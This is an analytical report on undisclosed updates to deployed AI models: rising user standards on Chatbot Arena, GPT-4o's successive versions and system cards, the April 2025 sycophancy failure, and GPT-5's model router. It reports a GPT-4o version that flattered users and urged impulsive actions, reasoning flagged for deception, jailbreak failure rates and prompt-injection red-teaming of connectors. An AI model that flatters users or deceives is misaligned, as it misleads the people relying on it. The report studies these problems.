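where q_a and q_b are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r is the quality the voter requires. For the same pair of models, rejections can increase if r rises, if voters look more closely and notice more flaws, or if the answers really do get worse. The researchers call either of the first two a rising standard. In their explanation, people judge an answer against all the AI models they have experienced, so as the others improve, a model that stays the same seems to decline.

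Voters continued to agree on which model was better. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13), while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The site's models improved enough that one from August 2024 could be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet over all votes, including those on new models, visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%).

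A change in who votes, such as from early enthusiasts to later skeptics, can't easily explain an increase this consistent. When the researchers compared votes only within each voter's own record, the increase was 1.90 points a month. When they also held the pair of models fixed, it was 2.30. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. However, the site identifies voters by their network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office or university.

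Harder prompts are a more serious alternative explanation. If people learned what the models could do and began to ask for more, both answers would fail more often, the better model would still win, and every model would be affected at once. The trend would appear among both returning voters and well-informed newcomers. So the stable ranking and the comparisons of voters can't distinguish higher standards from harder questions.

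The researchers therefore adjusted for language, length, and labels for features such as complexity, code and math, and the increase fell only to 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts without follow-up questions, it was 1.30. Both results are good reasons to doubt that harder prompts explain the whole increase. But the vote log does not contain the prompts, and two prompts with the same labels can differ greatly in difficulty. The study comes closest to repeating the same questions with a set of frequently recurring prompts. For these, the estimated increase was 1.61 points a month with a standard error of 0.96, giving a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 3.5, which includes zero.

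The third rival explanation is that the models did change. The researchers checked whether each model's answers became longer or shorter over time, which could reveal a new system prompt or output limit. Only 8 of 40 models passed their strict test of stability. Answers from "claude-3-opus-20240229", for example, became about 3% shorter each month, which could be due to changes in how the model was served or in what people asked. Among pairs of stable models, the increase in rejections was smaller, at 1.16 points a month, but still clear.

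One of the stable models was "gpt-4-1106-preview", which OpenAI had released just before the complaints about laziness. Its answers on Chatbot Arena showed no sign of getting shorter between November 2023 and August 2024. This fits OpenAI's claim that it had not changed the model, at least for the API, but doesn't show whether the model was lazier than its predecessor from the start.

Rising standards are probably a large part of the explanation, but the study can't measure how large. The average strength of the models on the site rose at a nearly constant rate, so the researchers can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over those months. They propose an experiment in which people use either stronger or weaker AI models and then rate the same saved answers.

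### Finding a fixed point of comparison

Complaints about Claude Code could still reflect real faults despite the Arena result. A standard that rises by one or two points a month should make dissatisfaction grow slowly for every model, which is a poor fit for complaints that surge within weeks around one product. The timing and content of the complaints are therefore useful. In Anthropic's account, "forgetful" and "repetitive" described the effects of deleted thinking quite accurately, and reports about usage limits pointed to the same bug. The company says users made it possible to find the faults by posting specific, reproducible examples.

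Complaints are also noisy. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

Logs record what the software did, regardless of the user's mood. But some of Vanik's measures, such as interruptions, reflect the user's behavior as much as the model's, since a stricter user would interrupt more often. Reads per edit also depend on the task. Even a perfect log of one person's work can't separate the effects of the model, its settings, and the user's expectations and habits if they all change at once.

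Chen, Zheng and Zhu show how a fixed reference helps. For each of 18 models, they used votes on pairs of other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher the verdicts had become, and subtracted that from the model's own trend. The subtraction removes any change that affects all the models equally, whether it comes from pickier users or harder prompts. It reduced the average increase from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. For example, if a chatbot's rejection rate rose 5 points over two months while that of unchanged reference models rose 3.4 points, only the remaining 1.6 points would need another explanation, such as an update.

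A team that depends on a coding tool could do something similar with a few dozen saved tasks, each with the original files and a test of the result. It would run the tasks repeatedly in three setups: Claude Code with default settings, Claude Code with fixed settings, and the API with the team's own unchanged software. If results got worse only in the first setup, the likely cause would be a changed default. If they got worse in only the first two, the fault would probably be in Claude Code, and if they got worse in all three, it would probably be in the model or the servers. Vanik's January logs, from before the trouble, could have been a source of such tasks, but Claude had deleted them.

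Complaints have a further weakness as evidence about safety, because people mostly report what inconveniences them. Users complain when a model refuses too much or writes bad code, and sometimes when it flatters them, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Someone who gets help with a dangerous request that the model used to refuse has no reason to report it.

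## Successive checkpoints under one name and one system card

OpenAI offered a model called GPT-4o in ChatGPT from May 2024 until February 2026. Its release notes list six general updates to the model in the first year. Each major update involved new post-training and so produced a new checkpoint, but OpenAI published only one full system card for GPT-4o, in August 2024. The history is unusually well documented because OpenAI explained how it had trained and tested one of the updates after that update went wrong.

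### GPT-4o's versions and the card that covered them

In the table, "none named" means that OpenAI's own note on the update does not point to any safety document.

| Date | In ChatGPT | In the API | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o launches | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | System card follows on August 8 |
| August 6, 2024 | No change listed | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Card two days later; unclear whether it covers this snapshot |
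| Week before August 12, 2024 | New version that users tended to prefer | chatgpt-4o-latest, from August 15 | None named |
| September 3, 2024 | Better use of files and memory | No change listed | None named |
| October 3, 2024 | Beta version trained to use canvas, an editing window | No change listed | None named |
| November 20, 2024 | More natural writing | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | None named |
| January 29, 2025 | Newer training data; better at science and images | Not in the documentation at first | None named |
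| March 27, 2025 | Better at instructions and code | chatgpt-4o-latest | None named |
| April 24–25, 2025 | Overly agreeable version | Not available at first | None named; two explanations after the withdrawal |
| April 28–29, 2025 | Return to an earlier version | No change listed | The same two explanations |
| May 12, 2025 | New system instructions for image generation | No change listed | None named |
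| February 2026 | Retired on February 13 | Alias removed on February 17 | |

OpenAI extended the GPT-4o system card once, in March 2025, with an addendum on the risks of the model's new image generation. So it was willing to supplement an old card when a model gained a new function, but it mentioned no similar addendum in its notes on the text updates.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) combines evidence about several checkpoints from roughly the spring and summer of 2024, and it is hard to tell exactly which ones. The columns in its main safety tables are headed "GPT-4o-early" and "GPT-4o-deployed", with no dated identifier. More than 100 outside testers, called red teamers, probed a series of snapshots from early March to late June 2024. For one test of biological risk, OpenAI trained a research-only version to answer dangerous questions without refusing. METR and Apollo Research, two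 independent evaluators, tested GPT-4o after OpenAI had released its text version to the public.

The word "deployed" may have been out of date on the day the card appeared. On Monday, August 12, OpenAI announced that a new GPT-4o had been running in ChatGPT "since last week", the same week it published the card. A reporter had already suspected a secret update because the answers felt different and faster, according to Tom's Guide's *I called it!*. Digital Trends (2024) reported that OpenAI described the new version as an improvement and "not a new frontier model". That label matters because OpenAI runs some of its safety tests only on models that might be at the frontier.

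The PDF and web editions of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) have the same date but report different results. In the PDF, an automated classifier rated 95% of GPT-4o's text answers to harmful requests as not unsafe. In the web edition, the figure is 99%. The implied failure rates, 5% and 1%, differ by more than many updates would cause. The two figures may come from different versions of the model or of the test, or one may be a correction.

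At least one statement in the card stopped being true of the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in the card that it had trained GPT-4o on data up to October 2023, but the January 2025 update extended the training data to June 2024. The update also raised GPT-4o's scores on science and math benchmarks. The card's risk ratings may not have changed, since a model can get better at science questions and still be of little help with a biological weapon. The Decoder noted that the new version was at first missing from the API documentation, which would have made the update harder for outsiders to check.

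The persuasion rating was the most likely to change. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness in text as barely medium. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than human writing overall, but did better in three of twelve comparisons. Several later updates changed how the model wrote and related to users, which could plausibly move a borderline result in either direction. OpenAI published no new persuasion score with any of these updates.

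### The sycophancy update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* in a language model is a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's interests. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in late April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

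OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is far more detailed. Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title as the second account, found the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

According to the second account, OpenAI starts each major update from a pre-trained model. It trains the model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

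For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed, among other things, how the model used memory and how recent its training data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. Suppose the total reward combines a main signal with user feedback:

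R = (1 − w) × r_main + w × r_user

Here w is the weight of user feedback. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. At w = 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66. If one change raises w to 0.3, it still scores higher, 0.75 to 0.69. But if two such changes raise w to 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70, and training favors flattery. OpenAI has not published its real signals or weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

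The update went through four kinds of checks before its full release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Whether the model behaved well in use | Some testers said it felt "slightly" off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
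| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The testers came closest to catching the problem. Some were uneasy about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The evaluations and the user trial had good results, and OpenAI chose to launch despite the testers' unease. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

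The user trial was a weak safeguard, for a reason OpenAI only partly explains. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just trained the model to earn those ratings. If people reward flattery in the moment, a model trained on their ratings will tend to do well in a trial that uses them. The good result was therefore much less independent of the training than it looked.

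OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for model behavior explicitly discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related issues, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but the launch process did not yet include that work. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned deliberate misuse, whereas sycophancy harms ordinary users who ask for advice in good faith. OpenAI said it had not appreciated how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal matters.

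OpenAI withdrew the update quickly by comparison. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

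OpenAI announced the update but gave little useful detail about it. On April 25, Sam Altman posted that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality", and Neowin noted that OpenAI was not sharing new benchmark results. In the release note, OpenAI said the model would be more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. OpenAI later admitted that its notes had included too little information.

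The system card reported no test of sycophancy, so the April model could have matched every refusal rate in it and still have been worse in a way that mattered for safety. OpenAI did discuss emotional reliance in the card, after early testers said things to the model like "This is our last day together", but only as a subject for further study. Tying the card to an exact version would have shown readers that OpenAI had not tested the April model for the card, but not that the model might be sycophantic.

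OpenAI's accounts also do not show how large the change was. The company did not publish a sycophancy score for the March version, the April version or the one it restored. It called the restored version "more balanced", but only relative to the version it had just withdrawn. The launch tests had never included sycophancy, so the earlier versions had also been released without being tested for it.

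### ChatGPT's default models since GPT-5

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, to add sycophancy tests, and to explain known limitations even when announcing small updates. It also concluded there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". But its stated practice was to describe safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", and it did not promise a card for every update.

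The next table matches later updates to ChatGPT's default models, and to the alias "chat-latest", with the safety documents that accompanied them.

| Date | Update | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant: better responses to people in distress | Addendum to the GPT-5 system card, October 27 |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: more conversational personality, through the system prompt | None named |
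| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: more measured tone | None named |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer teasers | None named |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant: easier to read | None named |
| June 24, 2026 | Unnamed Instant model | None named |
| August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | System card for the update |
| October 7, 2026 | Probably GPT-6 Sol | None named in the changelog |
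| November 24, 2026 | Unnamed model | None named in the changelog |

A document may exist even if it isn't mentioned. The changelog entries for "chat-latest" link to further pages, and OpenAI's notes have gaps. In late August 2026, for example, the Model Release Notes had no entry for the August 6 update, although OpenAI had published a card for it. A customer who relied on the notes would have missed both the update and its safety results.

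The October 2025 update is the best example of a documented change under an unchanged name. In the release note, OpenAI claimed, without giving figures, that GPT-5 Instant now did as well as the reasoning model on questions from people in acute distress. ChatGPT had previously been sending those questions to the reasoning model. In the addendum, published 24 days later, OpenAI compared the October 3 version of the default model with a version from August 15. The GPT-4o card never included a comparison of two dated versions.

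The comparison also revealed a gap in OpenAI's records. Its system card for GPT-5 is from August 7, and its Model Release Notes have no entry for the August 15 update, which OpenAI had announced on social media as a change to make GPT-5 warmer and friendlier. By October, the default model was therefore at least two versions removed from the one users received at launch.

OpenAI had a special reason to publish the October results, because the update was meant to improve safety. It had less incentive to publish safety results for updates to tone and style, and the release notes for those contain none. Yet the April 2025 failure began as an attempt to improve GPT-4o's personality. The January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant similarly aimed to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone. OpenAI may well have tested that change for sycophancy, as it had promised to, but it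 did not include a result in the release note.

OpenAI also seems to be keeping its promise to explain known limitations less consistently. In June 2025, it listed limitations when it updated ChatGPT's voice mode and launched o3-pro, a version of its reasoning model o3 that thinks for longer. Its notes on the five updates to the Instant models from October 2025 to May 2026 list none, apart from the removal of canvas in May. At least one of these updates probably had other drawbacks worth mentioning.

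### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Anthropic made a much larger change to Claude 3.5 Sonnet without renaming it. On October 22, 2024, four months after the original release, it released an upgraded version. The company reported that the new version solved 49.0% of the real programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, up from 33.4%. The upgrade also introduced computer use, which created new ways to misuse the model.

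A shared name is much less of a problem when the identifiers and documents change with the model. Many users were confused when Anthropic reused the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" for a new model, but Anthropic gave the new model its own dated identifier and published a model card addendum with new results. The US and UK AI safety institutes also tested the model before its release. Developers could therefore match each set of results to a snapshot, though users who saw only "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in the app could not.

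Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had dates in its identifiers, but its documentation came late. Google made the first version widely available on March 25, 2025, and published a model card only on April 16. It explained the delay by saying the release was experimental. New preview versions followed on May 6 and June 5, before the stable release on June 17. Test results recorded under the March identifier may no longer have described the model behind it after Google reportedly redirected the name to the newer preview in May. A label such as "experimental" or "preview" may be fair warning that a model will change, but people who use the model before the stable release face the same risks as users of a finished product.

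### When one card could cover several versions

Developers have a reasonable case for not writing a new card for each update. Most updates are incremental, developers rerun their internal safety tests before each one, and if the results haven't changed, a new card would mostly repeat the old one. In its account of the April failure, OpenAI said it runs its safety checks before even a small trial of a candidate model.

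A full evaluation also takes longer than the time between updates. The external red teaming for the GPT-4o system card lasted nearly four months and involved speakers of 45 languages. The September and November versions of GPT-4o were 78 days apart, and the January, March and April versions followed after 70, 57 and 29 days. If OpenAI had repeated the entire exercise each time, it would have had to either publish the results after replacing the model or delay every update, including those that fixed safety problems.

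When OpenAI released o3-pro, it referred readers to the o3 system card, explaining that both products use the same underlying model. This is a good reason to rely on the o3 card for traits that training has fixed in the weights, such as which requests the model tends to refuse. It is a weaker reason for dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI also reported that o3-pro outperformed o3 in science, math and programming. With more time to think, the same model might succeed at a harmful task that it would otherwise fail.

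For GPT-4.1, OpenAI instead said the model had passed its standard safety evaluations and put the detailed results on its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page it launched in May 2025. Such a page is far easier to update than a system card. How useful it is for assessing a particular model update depends on whether OpenAI records which version produced each score and keeps the old scores available.

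The developers' argument depends on what "unchanged" means. If a company finds no statistically significant difference between two versions, it may simply have used too few prompts. When each version answers n prompts, the 95% interval for the difference between their pass rates p₁ and p₂ is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Suppose both versions pass 95% of 200 prompts. The observed difference is zero, but the confidence interval extends 4.3 points in each direction, so the new version's true failure rate could be more than 9% if the old version's is 5%. With 2,000 prompts, the interval shrinks to about 1.4 points in each direction. Using the same prompts for both versions usually narrows it further. To show that a result has stayed the same, the company would have to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and show that the whole interval lies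 within it.

A company that compares each update only with the previous one can miss a cumulative decline. If it accepts a loss of one percentage point each time, five updates could lower a pass rate from 95% to 90%, doubling the failure rate, without any single loss exceeding the limit. Readers can apply the launch system card to a later model only if the company has compared that model with the version the card describes.

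The April 2025 update exposes a deeper weakness in the argument, because OpenAI reran its tests and got good results, yet the model was still unsafe for some users. Tests chosen at launch cover the risks the company had in mind then. For each update, a reader would also need to see tests of what the update was meant to change and of its likely side effects. For a warmer personality, these would include tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance.

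When OpenAI announced a warmer GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous personality. Testing for this was right, and a clear improvement on April. But OpenAI did not give a score, the number of prompts or a margin of error, and it compared the new personality only with the one before it. Readers therefore could not judge how large a rise the tests would have missed.

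For most updates, a company could provide the missing information in a short table instead of a new system card. The table would give the identifiers of the launch version and the new version, their scores on the same prompts under the same system prompt and safeguards, and the number of prompts behind each score. If OpenAI reruns its safety tests before every update, it must already have many of these numbers, and publishing them should take little work compared with producing them.

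## Automatic routing among several models behind one product name

Some products use a router to choose which of several models answers each message. A company can change what users get by adjusting the router, without changing any model's weights, so even complete test results for every model may not describe the product's behavior. GPT-5 in ChatGPT is the best-documented case. OpenAI described its router in the system card for the August 2025 launch, then adjusted it repeatedly, and by September 2026 had removed automatic switching for reasoning from most of its subscription plans.

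William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that developers have combined models since around 2018, and that outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 already used a router. OpenAI openly made a router part of the product it named GPT-5. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's model series, argues that this makes the meaning of "model" unclear, because the public now counts deployment architecture and safety mechanisms as part of the model.

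### How the GPT-5 router chose a model

OpenAI disclosed what the router reads and learns from, but not its architecture, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes. At launch, a message went through these steps:

1. The user typed a message into ChatGPT without having to pick a model.
2. The router considered the type of conversation, how complex the question was, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this".
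3. It sent the message to the fast model, gpt-5-main, or to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking.
4. If the user had reached a usage limit, a mini version of the model answered instead.
5. The answer appeared in the same chat window whichever model had written it.

A simple router could estimate the probability that a message needs reasoning and use the reasoning model whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold, say 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would send more messages to the reasoning model, increasing costs and waiting times.

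According to OpenAI, the router trains continuously on real signals, including when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. If a user gets a quick answer and then switches to the reasoning model, that suggests the router chose badly. These signals mostly measure satisfaction and accuracy. None of them would teach the router to send a dangerous request to the model more likely to refuse it, though OpenAI's list may be incomplete. Because training is continuous, the way the router divides requests among models could also change from week to week with no release to announce. Such a change would be a silent update if it materially affected behavior and OpenAI did not disclose it.

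The models behind the router performed very differently. On jailbreak prompts about violence, gpt-5-main failed 5.2% of the time and gpt-5-thinking failed 0.1% of the time. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% and gpt-5-main scored 25.5%. The mini version of the reasoning model scored 40.3%, so a user who had reached the limit on the full-size reasoning model could still get better health advice than a user whose question the router had classified as easy and sent to gpt-5-main.

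The mini model had a different weakness, factual recall. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking without web access got 55% right and 40% wrong. The mini version got 22% right and 26% wrong, which implies that it left about half unanswered. Someone who reached the limit mid-conversation would therefore have moved to a model that gave fewer correct answers but also fewer wrong ones.

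### The launch-day fault and later changes

GPT-5's router failed on its first day. Willison (2025) reproduces a post from August 8 in which Sam Altman said that the "autoswitcher" had been down for a chunk of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that Altman gave the same explanation in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He didn't say which models had answered in the meantime, but the fast model probably took many questions meant for the reasoning model. If so, every score in the day-old system card could have been correct for the model it measured while users with hard questions got much worse answers than the reasoning model's scores suggested.

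In the same post, Altman announced changes to the router's decision boundary and promised to show more clearly which model was answering. Later that month, OpenAI added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Users could also hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had written an answer, according to The Decoder. Some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to steer costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI did not disclose enough about the router to confirm or rule this out. Subscribers had a reason to leave the router on, because automatic switches to the reasoning model didn't count toward the weekly limit of 200 manually chosen Thinking messages, The Decoder reported.

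The router brought reasoning to many people who had never chosen it. The share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI reversed this for users of the free and cheapest paid plans by sending their questions to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note, which WIRED had spotted. The change was public and dated, but a free user who didn't read release notes could easily have missed it. By March 2026, these users could request reasoning through a menu.

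Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it from the main model menu to a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". While GPT-5.5 was the default, a user who selected Instant could still get an answer from Thinking, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT might not show a thinking trace if the reasoning was brief. Thinking's larger context windows (the amount of text the model can take into account) applied only when a user selected it manually, so a test of manually selected Thinking on a long document might not reflect what a routed user would get.

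On September 14, 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users worldwide. It did not mention Business or Enterprise accounts in its notice. OpenAI had said in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning abilities in a single model, and by October it seems to have largely done so. Users on most paid plans get GPT-6 Sol at every setting from Instant to Extra High, although the Pro setting uses GPT-6 Astra. Users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan get GPT-6 Luna. One product name still covers several models, but the user's plan and chosen setting now mostly determine which one they get.

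Other kinds of automatic switching have outlasted the original router or appeared since. The table includes both current and discontinued ones.

| What triggers the switch | What answers | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| A harder question (retired for most plans) | Reasoning model instead of the fast one | Usually a thinking trace |
| A usage limit, such as 160 messages in three hours on Plus with GPT-5.5 | Mini version until the limit resets | The mini model is not in the model menu |
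| A sensitive or emotional topic | A model meant to take extra care | ChatGPT names the active model if asked |
| Retirement of the model used in an old chat | Its newer counterpart | A dated release note |
| A spoken question that needs search or reasoning (since September 2026) | GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra | The user selects the model and effort |

Updates to the mini models can reach people who never see a new name. OpenAI replaced the fallback for its Instant models on April 9 and again on July 6, 2026. It announced both changes and described the July model as better at following a user's intent and less prone to factual errors, but gave no safety scores in either note. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) illustrates how much smaller models can differ, listing scores of 35 for GPT-5, 26 for GPT-5 mini and 20 for GPT-5 nano on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined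 measure of capability.

### Switching models for safety

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing another router. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, it could switch ChatGPT to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. He began by acknowledging "strong reactions" to GPT-4o's responses, so users had noticed something before he explained it. OpenAI had mentioned the idea earlier, but that would not have told users when a particular answer came from another model.

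The reactions are understandable, because OpenAI had let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o after complaints about the GPT-5 launch, and some of them now got a different model in the conversations where tone mattered most to them. A user who selects GPT-4o by name can reasonably expect to get it, while a user who leaves the choice to ChatGPT has accepted some switching. This difference weakens Turley's comparison of the new system to the existing routing of hard questions.

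OpenAI also had a good safety reason to switch models. On its sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. A person in distress who wants agreement may be much better off with gpt-5-thinking. The evidence on handling distress itself is less favorable. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tested gpt-5-thinking before launch, rated it highly overall but found room for improvement in how it detected and responded to some cases of mental or emotional distress. OpenAI may have sent these conversations to a later version that handled them better. If the October 3 update made GPT-5 Instant as good at handling acute distress as OpenAI claimed, much of the reason for switching away from it disappeared.

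Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This is weak disclosure, partly because users have to suspect a switch before they ask. The system also routed each message separately and switched models only temporarily, so if a user gets an unusually cautious answer and then asks "Which model are you?", that harmless question may go back to the default model. The reply could correctly name the active model but still mislead the user about which model wrote the previous answer. Labeling each message with the model that wrote it would avoid this problem.

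The detector will also miss some sensitive messages and flag some ordinary ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are truly sensitive, and that the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It would reroute 90 sensitive messages and 495 ordinary ones, so about 85% of the rerouted messages would not have needed the switch. The other ten sensitive messages would still go to the default model. A stricter threshold would reroute fewer ordinary messages but miss more sensitive ones. OpenAI has to make this trade-off whenever it adjusts the detector, and each adjustment changes the product's safety.

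When OpenAI retired automatic switching for reasoning in September 2026, it kept the option to switch models for safety. The notice does not specify what triggers a switch or which model takes over.

The safest model to route a request to depends on the risk. For someone in distress, it may be the model with the best judgment. If a request looks like preparation for a cyberattack, a company might prefer an older, less capable model, so that a legitimate security engineer still gets some help while an attacker gets less. The flagship model's capability scores would then overstate what flagged users could do with the product, and its refusal rates wouldn't apply to the flagged requests, because the older model would handle them.

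### Calculating a product's failure rate

Suppose a product uses two models. Model A breaks the company's policy on 0.5% of test prompts and model B on 2%. If w is the share of prompts that go to B, the product's failure rate is the weighted average

F = (1 − w) × 0.5% + w × 2%

Raising B's share of traffic from 20% to 60% raises F from 0.8% to 1.4%. The product now fails almost twice as often, although the company has not changed either model and both sets of published results are still correct.

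The GPT-5 system card gives failure rates that can be put into the formula, though it doesn't tie them to dated snapshots. For example, on jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking failed 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main failed 6.6% of the time. If the reasoning model handled 7% of such prompts, the product would fail on 6.2% of them. At 24%, it would fail on 5.1%. Those shares match the reported rise in reasoning use among Plus subscribers, but they count people rather than messages, so the result is only an illustration. It suggests that bringing reasoning to more users lowered the average failure rate only modestly, because the fast model probably still answered most messages.

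The share of all traffic can also be the wrong weight. A safety test consists of risky prompts, which make up a small part of what people send. Suppose 10,000 of a million messages are risky and B handles 20% of all messages, however the risky ones are routed. If B also gets 20% of the risky messages, 80 of them produce a violation. If the router sends 90% of the risky ones to B, perhaps because they tend to be short and look easy, 185 do. If it sends 90% of them to A instead, 65 do.

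Even the correct share of risky prompts may not be enough, because the router can match particular prompts with particular weaknesses. Let p(x) be the share of risky prompts of kind x, r(x) the proportion of that kind the router sends to B, and f_A(x) and f_B(x) the two models' failure rates on it. Then

F = Σₓ p(x) × [(1 − r(x)) × f_A(x) + r(x) × f_B(x)]

Suppose half of the risky prompts are plain and half are disguised as something innocent. Model A fails on 0.5% of each kind. Model B never fails on the plain ones but fails on 4% of the disguised ones, so its average is still 2%. In each row below, B receives 60% of the risky prompts.

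| How the router divides the prompts | Product's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60% of each kind go to B | 1.4% |
| B gets all the disguised prompts and a fifth of the plain ones | 2.2% |
| B gets all the plain prompts and a fifth of the disguised ones | 0.6% |

In the second row, the product does worse than either model did on its own test. Disguised prompts are meant to look harmless, so a router that saves its reasoning model for difficult questions might well produce this pattern. In the third row, the product is nearly as safe as A alone and may cost much less. A reader who knew both models' average scores and the exact share of risky traffic each received could not tell these cases apart.

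These averages don't apply to a determined attacker, who will look for the weakest model. Users can partly influence a router that responds to wording, and after OpenAI added the Fast mode, they no longer needed to trick it. For an attacker, the relevant figure on the non-violent crime prompts was closer to gpt-5-main's 6.6% than to any average across models.

Long conversations are also harder to test because they can mix answers from both models. If the router sends each message to B with a 20% probability, independently of the others, about 89% of ten-message conversations will include at least one answer from B (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Any later answer from A then builds on text that B wrote. OpenAI's production benchmarks include conversations with many turns, but testing each model separately can't show how A behaves after B has given part of a harmful answer.

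Routing can also improve one safety measure while worsening another. OpenAI decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggers extra safeguards. Sending more messages to it should reduce policy violations, since it resists jailbreaks better, but it also gives more people access to the model whose knowledge worries OpenAI most. Another benefit is that OpenAI can monitor the model's reasoning for signs of deception, which it flagged in about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. A fast model that answers without reasoning produces no such text to check.

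### Testing the routed product as a whole

OpenAI tested more than isolated models before the GPT-5 launch. More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on red-teaming campaigns, some of them inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it also tested the final product end to end. In one two-week exercise, two outside groups attacked ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email, with malicious instructions hidden in content. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI deployed fixes before release. Such tests can find faults that tests of a single model would miss. But the campaigns were designed to assess gpt-5-thinking, and the connector exercise provides little evidence of how often the router sends a dangerous question to a model that will answer it.

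Routing is hard for outsiders to study. Tests through the API bypassed ChatGPT's router. Abraham and Bucknall left routing out of their measurements because no provider they studied disclosed a request's route in its API responses. Safety routing could also help explain why the same model sometimes behaves differently in ChatGPT and through the API, but testers can't check this without seeing the route.

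Testing through the chat window is slow. To estimate a failure rate of about 1.4% to within half a percentage point, a tester would need roughly 2,100 prompts. At the GPT-5.5 limit of 160 messages every three hours, that would take one Plus account about 39 hours. A tester who ignored the limit would mix answers from the mini model with the rest. OpenAI's terms also prohibit extracting data from ChatGPT automatically, so the tester might have to enter the prompts and record the answers by hand. The result would cover only one plan with one group of settings.

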